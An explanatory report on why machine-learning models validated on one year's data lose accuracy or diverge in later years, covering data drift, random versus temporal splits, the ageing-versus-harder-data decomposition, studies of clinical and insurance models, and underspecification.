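# Why machine-learning models validated on one year's data can diverge in later years

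## What does a validation score promise, and for how long?

A prediction model is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown, such as whether a patient will need a hospital bed, how much shops will sell next month, or whether an email is spam. In machine learning, a computer program works out the rule from past examples with known answers. Before release, developers test the model on other past cases that they did not use to build it. Hospitals and banks usually adopt a model because it did well on this test, but they then use it on cases that arose after the test.

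Many models stay in use for years after release with their parameters unchanged. Such a model is called a *frozen model*, and its *age* is the time between the end of its training data and the data it is now used on. Whether the original test result is still informative about an old frozen model depends on how the test works and what assumptions it rests on.

### Training, held-out data and the assumption behind the score

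Developers usually train these models by supervised learning, using cases with inputs, written X, and known outcomes, written Y. For an emergency department, X might hold a patient's age, means of arrival, complaint and vital signs, and Y whether the hospital admitted the patient. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the true outcome, computes a penalty for the mismatch (the loss), and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training cases. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes this average from the quantity developers care about, the expected loss over the whole population that the cases came from. Developers can't compute the expected loss directly because they don't have data for the whole population.

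A low loss on the training cases is little evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since a program that only stores each case with its answer would score perfectly on the training cases and have to guess at anything new. Developers therefore divide their data into a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to help choose among settings and candidate models, and a test set for a final check, ideally done only once. In this report, a model's *validation score* is its score on validation or test data from the same period as its training data.

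*Generalization in Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, sets out why such a score deserves trust. Take a finished classifier f and n fresh cases, and count the share that f gets wrong:

measured error = (number of cases where f(x) ≠ y) / n

Each fresh test case is in effect a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with probability ε, the classifier's error rate in the population. The fraction wrong among n cases is an unbiased estimate of ε, meaning that it equals ε on average. Its standard deviation is √(ε(1 − ε)/n), which is at most √(0.25/n). With 2,500 test cases, the standard deviation is at most one percentage point. With 10,000, the measured error is within one point of the true error about 95% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a stricter bound that does not rely on large-sample approximations, requires about 18,400 cases for the same accuracy.

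This guarantee covers only one classifier, chosen without looking at the test cases. If a team tries twenty classifiers on one test set, there is a good chance that at least one will score misleadingly well. Designing the next model after seeing the last result also lets information from the test leak into the design.

The calculation also requires the test cases and the later cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, or "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). The formula does not account for when the cases were collected. A test set of a million cases from 2024 gives a very precise estimate of the 2024 error rate, but it is evidence about 2026 only if the two years are alike.

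In one early case, validation scores failed to carry over because the test data came from different people, not from a later time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes a handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the official test digits. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later mixed the two sources across both sets, with no writer appearing in both. The result was MNIST, which was the field's standard practice dataset for years. His remedy requires data from both populations, and data from next year's patients doesn't exist yet.

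In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the medical statisticians Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a single validation study as a snapshot of one place, population and period. In their view, every prediction model eventually goes out of date, usually at a time nobody has specified.

### What the scores measure

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. For numerical outcomes such as sales, the *mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. R² rescales it so that 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on always predicting the average.

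Many models return a probability, which can be judged separately on discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank cases by risk. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, glossary). *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the outcome. The expected calibration error averages the gap between predicted and observed values over groups of similar predictions.

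Halving every predicted risk ruins a model's calibration but doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Poor calibration matters wherever people act on a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues note that if doctors recommend a biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive prostate cancer, a model that overstates the risk will lead to unnecessary biopsies for many men.

### Random and temporal splits

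Developers can divide their data into training and test sets in two ways. In a *random split*, they assign cases to the sets at random, regardless of date. In a *temporal split*, they train the model on earlier cases and test it on later ones, just as it will be used on later cases once deployed.

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) examines 82,402 adult attendances at the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital, in England, between April 2019 and April 2020. The researchers split the records by date. They trained a model to predict hospital admission on the first 40,309 attendances, then tested it on 37,367 later ones from before the pandemic and 4,726 from its first weeks. AUROC was 0.856 on the first test group and 0.826 on the second. A random split of the same records would have hidden most of this drop.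 Pandemic attendances make up less than 6% of the total, so they would hardly have changed a pooled score. Some would also have been in the training set, so the model would have learned from pandemic data that no model released in 2019 could have had.

When neighbouring cases resemble one another, a random split inflates a model's score even in stable years. Stanford MSE 125's *Validation beyond the random split*, a course chapter, fits three simple regressions to monthly US retail sales from before 2020. One uses recent months, one uses a straight-line trend, and one uses the annual cycle and sales from the same month a year earlier. On a random split, all three have an R² above 0.9. When the models are trained on data up to 2012 and tested on later years, R² falls to 0.38 for the recent-months model and 0.45 for the trend model, but is still 0.94 for the seasonal model. In the random split,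 a test month from 2010 has the months on either side of it in the training set, so a model only has to fill a gap between known values.

R² drops partly because sales vary less over seven years than over twenty-seven, which leaves less variation for a model to explain. It is safer to compare errors within the later window. They average about $27 billion a month for the recent-months model, $26 billion for the trend model and $9 billion for the seasonal one. Repeating the previous year's figure for the same month gives an average error of $16 billion, so two models with excellent random-split scores have larger errors than a forecast that requires no fitting.

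Random splits do not always overstate performance this much. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random splits with splits by date for three models of click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click. With one starting date, AUROC was about 0.014 higher on the random split than on the nearest later data; with another, the two agreed to within 0.001. In *Nationwide prediction of type 2 diabetes comorbidities*, a registry study, random splits gave consistently higher AUROCs than splits by date of diagnosis, but the differences were not statistically significant.

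Collins and colleagues advise against temporal splits while a model is under development, because training on the older records builds a model of outdated care and training on the newer ones leaves only a historical test. They would rather use all the data to build the model, estimate the optimism in its measured performance by resampling, and evaluate it on new patients afterwards. That is sound advice for making the best model from a limited number of records, but it leaves durability to be tested in the later evaluation. They recommend repeating that evaluation because they expect performance to deteriorate as populations and health care change.

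### Three ways for the data to drift

Write P_t(X, Y) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at time t, that is, how often each combination of the two occurs. Probability theory allows two ways of factoring it:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X) · P_t(Y | X) = P_t(Y) · P_t(X | Y)

*Data drift* is any change in this joint distribution over time, and the factors separate three kinds.

In *covariate shift*, P_t(X) changes while P_t(Y | X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose mix of customers changes in age or income, while customers of a given age and income behave as before. A model that was right for every X would stay right, but real models predict some cases better than others, so their average score falls if the cases they predict poorly become more common.

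In *label shift*, P_t(Y) changes while P_t(X | Y) stays the same. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same all year. The right prediction for a given patient still changes. If 80% of people with a disease have a cough, as do 10% of people without it, then a cough implies a 47% chance of the disease when one person in ten has it. When one in fifty has it, the same cough implies a 14% chance, but a frozen model would still return 47%.

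*Concept drift* is a change in P_t(Y | X), which means the same input comes to imply a different outcome. For example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, a patient with unchanged symptoms can receive a different diagnosis. Label shift also changes P_t(Y | X), as the cough example shows, so *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) separates the two by also requiring P(X) to stay the same in concept drift. The change is hardest to notice under that condition. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example that if every "cat" became a "dog" overnight and the photographs stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the photographs alone.

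Real data seldom show only one kind of drift. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025, in which both the mix of subjects and the terminology change. The names for drift also vary across the literature. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, reports that a growing number of publications use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Duckworth and colleagues use "data drift" for changes in the inputs alone.

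### Changed data, changed scores and changed models

People also use the word "drift" for quite different events. The data may change, the score of a frozen model may change (*performance drift*), or a provider may replace the model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured all three. They trained an admission model on 133,814 emergency presentations from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital near Perth, Australia, then tested it, unaltered, on each quarter from 2018 to 2023.

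The data changed between the two periods. A second model, trained to tell the earlier records from the later ones, reached an AUROC of 0.701, where 0.5 would have meant it could not distinguish them. The frozen model's AUROC improved from 0.860 in the 2016–17 data to an average of 0.875 afterwards, but its expected calibration error worsened from 0.012 to 0.047. The earlier figures are training results, so the 0.012 may be somewhat too low. Data drift does not by itself show whether a model has become worse, or by which measure.

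Williams and colleagues also retrained the model every six months, which brought the average AUROC to 0.893 and the calibration error to 0.026. Those figures describe a series of new models. A provider who reports them under the original product's name is showing that the product was well maintained, but a reader who attributes them to the original model will overestimate how well it lasted.

### Decline and divergence

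*Decline* means that a single model scores worse on later data than it did in validation. Van Calster and colleagues cite the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish records from 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died.

Models diverge when their scores are nearly equal on validation data but not on later data. Suppose models A and B both have a validation accuracy of 85%. If both later score 80%, they have declined without diverging, perhaps because the later cases are harder. If A later scores 86% and B 78%, they have diverged, even though A has not declined. Comparing the two on the same later cases removes the effect of any difficulty that affects both equally.

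Divergence can change which model is the best choice, whereas a decline shared equally by all the models does not. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian Coast Guard ship, two families of models swapped ranks when the data were split chronologically instead of randomly. The tree-based models' training and test scores were close together on random splits but far apart on the chronological one.

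The retail forecasts are a looser illustration. The seasonal model already led on the random split, at 0.975 against 0.907 and 0.933, and the course refitted each model for each split instead of keeping it fixed. A strict case needs models that start out tied, to within the uncertainty of their scores. With 10,000 test cases and an uncertainty of up to one percentage point on each accuracy, a half-point difference between two models is no reason to prefer either.

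Validation scores are closest when the same model is trained several times, changing only the random starting values of its parameters. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, trained each model this way fifteen times. The scores of these near-identical copies generally varied more on later data than on a random split, an example of what researchers call underspecification.

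## How often do frozen models get worse, and is age the cause?

The most widely quoted figure for how often models get worse is 91%. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four types of model on 32 datasets, tested them at many ages, and reported that 91% of the combinations of model and dataset degraded. Two companies that sell model-monitoring software have since used the figure in headlines about machine learning in general, NannyML in *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) and Fiddler AI in *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*. The experiment supports a narrower claim, and it leaves open whether age made the models worse.

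### The ageing experiment

Two of the 32 datasets record the weather in Basel, and the task for these was to predict the next day's temperature or humidity. Four record how long patients waited for examinations at a hospital's outpatient facilities, 15 record departure delays at US airports, and 11 record the daily closing prices of large US companies' shares. The model types were ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large coefficients), random forests (averages of many decision trees), gradient boosting (trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it) and neural networks.

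This gives 128 pairs of model type and dataset, and for each pair Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 releases. In each simulation they picked a random release date t0, trained the model on the preceding year of data, picked a random age dT, and tested the unaltered model on data from dT days later. They then divided its error at that age by its error at release:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

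A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a ratio of 2 means its mean squared error has doubled. If the outcome varies as much as before, doubling the error lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, and an R² of 0.7 to 0.4. The researchers kept only pairs with a starting R² between 0.7 and 0.9, to imitate models good enough to release. They also kept only datasets whose outcome showed no abrupt change, because they wanted to know whether models fail while the data look normal.

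They plotted the ratio against age for each pair, with curves for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the mildest pattern, the median rose gradually and sometimes fell back. Some curves stayed nearly flat. One model of the hospital data kept nearly the same error for several years, even though the data contained serious outliers and drifted downward.

Other pairs of model and dataset stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On the Basel weather data, the neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data with the same training and test periods. The researchers could not link the neural network's failure to any particular change in the data.

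Elsewhere the median stayed low while the two outer percentiles moved apart. Every point on these charts is a separate release, so a widening gap means the same type of model did well after some release dates and badly after others. A team that releases one model gets one of those outcomes and can learn little from the median about which one it will be.

Several curves rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, including some for flight delays and patient waiting times, where the researchers had seen no seasonal pattern in the outcomes themselves. When they trained the weather network on three months of data instead of twelve, the cycle became stronger and its peaks higher.

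### What the 91% counts

Vela and colleagues do not state how much worse a model had to become, or by what age, to count as degraded. They use a doubling of error as a cut-off, but only in a chart of how likely each type of model is to remain accurate on two of the datasets. Without a threshold, a pair whose median error rose by 5% may count the same as the network that broke down.

The measured rate of degradation can depend heavily on how degradation is defined. In a master's thesis, *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, Víquez Segura (2023) reran a version of the experiment with explicit error limits. In one part, gradient boosting models forecast daily demand for taxis in New York. Of 1,500 models, 1,129 had an average error below 10% on their test data and went on to the ageing test, where an error above 15% counted as degradation.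 In that test, 22.9% of predictions were degraded, but all 1,129 models crossed the limit at least 27 times on the 180 days tested. The degraded share is therefore about 23% if one counts predictions, or 100% if one counts models that crossed the limit at least once.

For weekly avocado sales, the same thesis reports that 11.7% of predictions were bad and that 91.4% of models had at least five bad weeks. The similarity to the famous 91% is a coincidence. The two avocado figures are hard to reconcile, because if each model made 24 weekly predictions, as the set-up implies, five or more bad weeks for 91.4% of models would make at least 19% of all predictions bad.

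Keeping only models with a test error below 10% also biases the comparison. Some will have passed because their test period happened to be easy, and their error would tend to rise afterwards even if the underlying patterns in the data stayed the same.

The choice of datasets also limits what the 91% figure shows. Of the 32 datasets, 26 concern airports or shares. Delays at different US airports have common causes, such as storms and late incoming aircraft, and shares rise and fall together with the market. The 128 pairs are therefore far from independent, and it may be more realistic to treat them as four case studies. In every pair, the model predicts a number from a table of data after training on one year's data. None involves images, text or a diagnosis. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that most clinical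 AI models lose substantial effectiveness within years, although the experiment's only medical data concern waiting times.

The design probably understates the problem in one respect, because Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, where they expected models to do worst. Their experiment does show that sound models of standard types can lose much of their accuracy on data that look unremarkable, often at very different speeds.

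### Can a model age while its data stay the same?

Vela and colleagues go further and treat ageing as a separate phenomenon from data drift. They say drift may trigger ageing but cannot entirely explain it, and they believe its true causes lie in the models. They argue that some models stay accurate on drifting data, and that two models can fare quite differently on the same data, as in Basel. They also argue that random release dates minimise the influence of changes in the data over the whole period.

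A short calculation shows how much a frozen model can contribute by itself. Let f be the model and ℓ(f(x), y) the penalty for predicting f(x) when the outcome is y. The expected error at time t is the average penalty, weighted by how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs:

R_t(f) = Σ P_t(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

The change since release, at time 0, is then

R_t(f) − R_0(f) = Σ [P_t(x, y) − P_0(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

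The penalties are the same at both dates because neither the model nor the scoring rule has changed. If every combination is also as common as before, each bracket is zero and the expected error does not change. The measured error on a finite test set will still vary by chance, but it should not trend upward as the model gets older unless the data drifts.

Drift does not always make a model worse, however, because the penalties determine how much each change matters. Suppose half of an airport's flights leave in the morning and half in the evening. One model misjudges 10% of both. Another misjudges 2% of morning flights and 18% of evening flights, so its overall error rate is also 10%. If evening flights grow to three-quarters of the total, the first model's error rate stays at 10% and the second's rises to 14%. Both models face the same change in the mix of flights, but their penalties differ.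 That is enough to explain the contrast between the neural network and ridge regression in Basel, without any ageing process apart from drift. Vela and colleagues are right that drift alone does not predict which model will fail, but this doesn't show that a model can fail without drift.

The absence of visible drift in the researchers' data doesn't settle whether age is the cause either. They screened only for abrupt changes in the outcome, P_t(Y). The inputs, or the relation between inputs and outcome, can change while the outcome looks much the same. The screen also misses gradual change. The researchers describe the data behind some of the explosive failures as showing moderate, predictable growth, which is a form of drift.

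Random release dates do not remove drift from the comparison either. The researchers drew release dates from the same range for every age, so older models were tested on later dates on average. With ten years of data and ages of up to five years, new models were tested mostly on the first half of the decade and five-year-old models mostly on the second. If flights became harder to predict over the decade, the error ratio would rise with age even if a model trained the week before did no better than an old one.

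The 365-day cycles also look more like an effect of the calendar than of age, because a model's age only increases and so cannot alone explain a rise in error that later reverses. Suppose that any model's mean squared error is twice as large in winter as in summer. Six months after release, the ratio of current error to error at release is 2 for a model released in summer and 0.5 for one released in winter, which average 1.25. After twelve months, both ratios are back at 1. The chart would show a yearly cycle even though retraining would not have reduced any model's error.

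Data with a long memory come closest to showing ageing without drift. Suppose a region has wet and dry spells that each last a few years, in proportions that stay constant over a century. A model trained in a dry year will do well while the dry spell continues and worse once the rain returns. The same kind of decline follows any release date, and the climate is not changing in the long run, so Vela and colleagues have some reason to describe ageing relative to the time of training. But the data the model receives do change from year to year, and the climate looks stable over the century only because those changes average out.

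### Harder data or an older model

Even when a model's score clearly falls, the model's age may have little to do with it. Later cases may be harder to predict for old and new models alike. Separating these explanations requires a second model trained on current data.

Write A(s, t) for the score at time t of a model trained on data from time s. The score at validation is then A(s, s), and the score of the same frozen model on later data is A(s, t). A fresh model of the same type, trained and tested at time t, scores A(t, t). Adding and subtracting that last quantity splits the decline into two parts:

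A(s, s) − A(s, t) = [A(s, s) − A(t, t)] + [A(t, t) − A(s, t)]

The first bracket is the change in difficulty, or how much worse even a current model does on the later data. The second is the *ageing effect*, or how much worse the old model does than the current one on the same cases. Suppose a model scored 0.90 at validation and scores 0.80 now, while a current model scores 0.84. Of the 10-point decline, 6 points come from harder data and 4 from the model's age. Retraining could recover only the 4 points caused by age.

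*Tracking Adaptation Time*, a 2026 workshop paper by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, argues that researchers routinely misread this kind of decline. Benchmarks of change over time, such as Wild-Time, usually compare accuracy on data from the training period with accuracy on later data, and readers take the gap to mean that the model failed to keep up. The paper instead proposes the ratio A(s, t) / A(t, t), which in the example above is 0.80 / 0.84, or about 95%.

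Their clearest case uses portraits from American high-school yearbooks between 1930 and 2013, which the models classify as male or female. One model was about 99% accurate on portraits from its own period, around 1970, and about 77% accurate on later ones. That 77% was roughly 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later years, so from these rounded figures, those models must have scored about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 reflect portraits that had become harder to classify, and about 9 reflect the model's age.

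The 90% retention figure makes the old model look better than it was, because it includes accuracy that guessing would achieve. If the sexes are balanced, guessing would get about half of the portraits right, so the old model was 27 points above chance, compared with 36 for a fresh one. It had therefore lost a quarter of its accuracy above chance. Xiong and colleagues correct for chance in their ageing measure for AUROC by dividing the shortfall by the fresh model's score minus 0.5.

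The workshop paper also caps the ratio at 1, which hides any case where an older model beats a fresh one. The hospital results below include such cases.

If the fresh reference model has more training data than the old model had, part of its lead comes from the amount of data rather than its date. The fresh model also learns from the same months it is tested on, which no released model can do. A(t, t) is therefore an upper limit, and even a team that retrains every month will fall slightly short of it.

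### How much does age alone cost?

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, measured the ageing effect on 1,010 tasks, each of which involved predicting one outcome in one year. The 242 outcomes were 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 kinds of medical procedure, all predicted three months ahead. The data came from an American insurer and covered more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

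For each task, the researchers trained one logistic regression on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then compared them on current-year records from held-out patients. They counted a task as affected if the current-year model's AUROC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They found 98 affected tasks, or 9.7%.

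Most of the affected tasks were in 2020, the pandemic year. All 242 outcomes had a task that year, and 62 of those tasks, about 26%, were affected. In earlier years, 36 of 768 were affected, or about 5%. Of those 36, 32 involved laboratory results, and some reflect changes in record-keeping. Between 2017 and 2018, for instance, laboratories switched formulas for estimating kidney function, and the results appeared under a different code. When Ji and colleagues merged the codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both scored about 0.91 on the 2018 data.

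The share of affected tasks is very different when subgroups of patients are considered. In 93.0% of tasks, Ji and colleagues found at least one subgroup for whom the old model was worse. To find these subgroups, they compared the two models' errors on each patient and fitted a decision tree to describe the patients on whom the old model did worse. They then tested the difference on patients held out from this search.

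This holdout makes it unlikely that the subgroups are noise, but 93% is not a rate of decline. A subgroup's definition may include the outcome itself. The researchers give the example of cancer screening that starts at 45 instead of 50. An old model will then tend to miss cancers among people aged 45 to 50 who are later diagnosed, a group no doctor could identify in advance. The result also depends on the search method. In a trial on five common diagnoses, decision trees found 14 affected subgroups while logistic regression and random forests found none, so the researchers chose decision trees. The 93% is evidence that a stable average can hide patients whom an old model serves badly, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

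Ji and colleagues also tried checking only for a falling score, without a fresh model for comparison. That test flagged 72 tasks, but in 35 of them the fresh model was not meaningfully better, so age was not the problem. In one of these, predicting slow blood clotting in 2018, the 2017 model had lost accuracy but the 2018 model did about equally well. The test also missed 61 of the 98 tasks with a real ageing effect. For example, colonoscopies fell from 1.2% of cases to 0.8% in 2020, and the 2019 model's AUROC rose that year, but a model trained on 2020 data was clearly better still.

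Their figures for predicting a first diagnosis of headache in 2020 show the split in real data. They built one pair of models from the previous 30 days of each patient's records and another pair from the previous 365 days. The table lists these alongside the yearbook portraits and the worked example. A negative number under "harder data" means the later cases were easier.

| Task | Score at validation | Old model, later data | Fresh model, later data | Harder data | Ageing effect |
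|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Yearbook portraits (accuracy, approximate) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Headache, 30 days of records (AUROC) | 0.6377 | 0.6160 | 0.6335 | 0.0042 | 0.0175 |
| Headache, 365 days of records (AUROC) | 0.6844 | 0.6777 | 0.6915 | −0.0071 | 0.0138 |

With 365 days of records, the old model's score fell by only 0.0067, but the later cases had become easier, which hid about half of an ageing effect of 0.0138. The Australian admission model described earlier may be similar. Its AUROC rose after release, but regularly retrained models averaged 0.018 higher over the same period. If that gap came from newer data rather than more data, the frozen model had aged even though its score improved.

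Ji and colleagues tested only models that were one year out of date. A loss of 0.005 a year would never cross their threshold, but it would add up to 0.025 in five years. Measuring losses over longer gaps requires a different design, such as the one in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026). They used records of 107,653 admissions to intensive care in 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They trained a separate gradient-boosting model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients admitted in 2018.

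The model trained on 2008 data predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.8516, and the one trained on 2017 data with 0.8783. The model that was nine years older therefore scored 0.027 lower, or about 0.003 per year, which is well below the threshold in the insurance study. The 2013 data gave the best score, 0.8809, but its lead of 0.0026 over 2017 could easily be chance. Newer data improved predictions of how many days a patient would stay more steadily, but the average error fell only from 2.72 days to 2.62.

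Zhao and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.907 for the same type of model, but that figure comes from random splits of all eleven years, with several times as much training data. Measuring the ten-year decline from 0.907 to 0.852 would therefore give twice the true figure. Comparing models that were each trained on a single year of data and tested on the same patients avoids both problems. The result covers only how well the models ranked patients, not whether the predicted risks were still accurate.

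Models for other medical predictions have gotten worse faster. Xiong and colleagues trained models to predict suicide attempts within a year among mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Their simplest models each used one year of data. On average, the eight-year-old models had lost more than 17% of a fresh model's AUROC above chance. Fresh models of this kind had an average AUROC of 0.763, so the loss was around 0.045. By the same measure, the oldest Hong Kong model had lost about 7%, using the 2017 model in place of a fresh one.

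The inputs may partly explain the difference. The Hong Kong models relied heavily on age, level of consciousness and urine output, which hospitals measure in much the same way from year to year. The suicide models used counts of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests from patients' records, and the hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes during the study. Neither study tested this explanation.

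*AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reports one of the worst declines. The researchers used public hospital data to imitate two commercial systems for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over a decade, the AUROC of one neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.525, little better than chance. The researchers called this the most notable decline among the models they built, so it indicates how large a decline can be rather than what is typical. The drop in score also combines the effect of the model's ageing with any change in how hard the cases were to predict.

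These results don't give a single rate at which models get worse with age. In the insurance data, one year of age made little difference to most tasks before 2020, and ten-year-old data still gave a useful ranking of patients in Hong Kong. Suicide prediction worsened considerably more over eight years. The pandemic was the event that most clearly raised the share of affected tasks, and it reached models of every age at the same time. Age is better understood as a measure of how long the world has had to change than as a cause of decline in itself.

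A model's decline with age also has to be read alongside its starting score, because a model that starts low has less room to get worse. Xiong and colleagues tested a very cautious method that lost only about 5% in eight years, much less than the simple models, but its fresh models averaged an AUROC of 0.730, the lowest of the five methods compared.

The decomposition shows why two models that tie at validation can later diverge. Suppose both scored 0.90 at validation, retrained versions of both now score 0.84, and the old versions score 0.80 and 0.83. Harder data lowered both scores by 6 points. Ageing lowered one by a further 4 points and the other by 1, which accounts for the whole 3-point gap. If the retrained versions no longer tie, part of the gap arises because the later data suit one type of model better than the other, and retraining both would not close that part.

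## Why can models with the same validation score part ways later?

Two models with the same validation score can differ in which cases they get wrong, as the two airport models did, or in which clues they rely on. These differences may not show in the scores until the data change.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give the best-known account of this problem, which they call *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). The team, based mostly at Google, first circulated the paper as a preprint in 2020.

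### What training leaves open

Write L(f) for a model's expected loss on data from the training period, and L* for the lowest loss that any model of the chosen type can reach. The models within a small tolerance ε of the best form the set

R_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Statisticians call the models that score within a chosen tolerance of the best one the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says the tolerance is usually equivalent to a 1 to 3% drop in accuracy.

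A training pipeline, the procedure that turns raw data into a finished model, returns one member of this set. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour and Heller list some of the factors that can determine which one, including the random seed that sets the initial parameters, the order of the training cases, and even the hardware. These factors are unrelated to medicine or retail sales. Developers usually want more from a model than a low loss. They may want a kidney model to respond to a patient's blood chemistry and not to the ward's timetable, but unless they build that requirement into the pipeline, training selects only for low loss.

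In an underspecified problem, some near-best models would still work after the data changes and others would not, and the pipeline does not favor the ones that would. This differs from a *structural conflict*, in which low loss on the training period's data conflicts with good performance later. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one X-ray machine, and that machine leaves a visible mark on the image. If using the mark lowers the loss enough, every near-best model will use it. When the hospital replaces the machine, these models all lose accuracy together instead of diverging.

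The two problems also need different remedies. To fix a structural conflict, developers have to change the data or the training objective, and probably accept a lower validation score. If the problem is underspecification, they can use extra information to pick out a better model with little or no reduction in the score. However, agreement between models does not show that they are sound. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) points out that models relying on the same misleading cue make the same mistakes, and so agree more often.

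### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard epidemic model that has only two unknown parameters. Let s be the share of the population still susceptible and i the share currently infected. The disease spreads at a rate β, and people stay infectious for D days on average:

ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − i/D

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·i. Infections grow exponentially at the rate r = β − 1/D. r can be estimated from case counts in the first weeks, but many pairs of β and D give the same r.

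Suppose the counts show growth of r = 0.1 per day, which doubles infections about every seven days. An infectious period of 7 days with β = 0.243 fits these counts, and so does a period of 28 days with β = 0.136. The two fits imply different values of R0, the number of people whom one case infects in a fully susceptible population:

R0 = βD = 1 + rD

This gives R0 = 1.7 for the 7-day fit and 3.8 for the 28-day fit.

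To find the peak of each epidemic, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s)

Integrating from the start of the epidemic, where s ≈ 1 and i ≈ 0, gives

i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0

Infections stop rising when new cases just balance recoveries, that is, when β·s = 1/D, or s = 1/R0. Putting this value into the previous line gives the share infected at the peak:

i_peak = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

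At the epidemic's peak, about 10% of the population is infected if R0 = 1.7, and about 39% if R0 = 3.8. A health service that planned for the smaller epidemic but got the larger one would have nearly four times as many patients as it expected.

By the time 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.098 in the 7-day fit and 0.099 in the 28-day fit, a difference that ordinary noise in daily counts would hide. The fit a program returns depends on the value of D where it starts searching. More counts from the same early weeks would make the estimate of r more precise but would barely improve the estimate of D. A small study of how long patients remain infectious could distinguish between the two fits.

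The disease parameters β and D stay constant throughout this example, and only the share of susceptible people moves into a range that the early data did not cover. Two models can therefore diverge without any concept drift.

### The gap comes from the cases where models disagree

For two models that answer yes or no, a short calculation shows what any later gap must consist of. Where the models give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases add nothing to the difference between their scores. Where they give different answers, exactly one is right. Let d be the share of cases on which models A and B disagree, and a the share of those disagreements in which A is right. Then

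accuracy of A − accuracy of B = d·a − d·(1 − a) = d·(2a − 1)

Suppose models A and B are both 90% accurate at validation and disagree on 10% of cases, with each right on half of those. The gap in their accuracy is 0.10 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0. Later, the kinds of cases they disagree on become common, and disagreement rises to 40% of cases, with A right on 80% of those and B on 20%. The gap is now 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

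If both models are as accurate as before on the cases where they agree, A now scores about 89% and B about 65%. Someone monitoring only A would see a drop of about one point and might conclude that little had changed.

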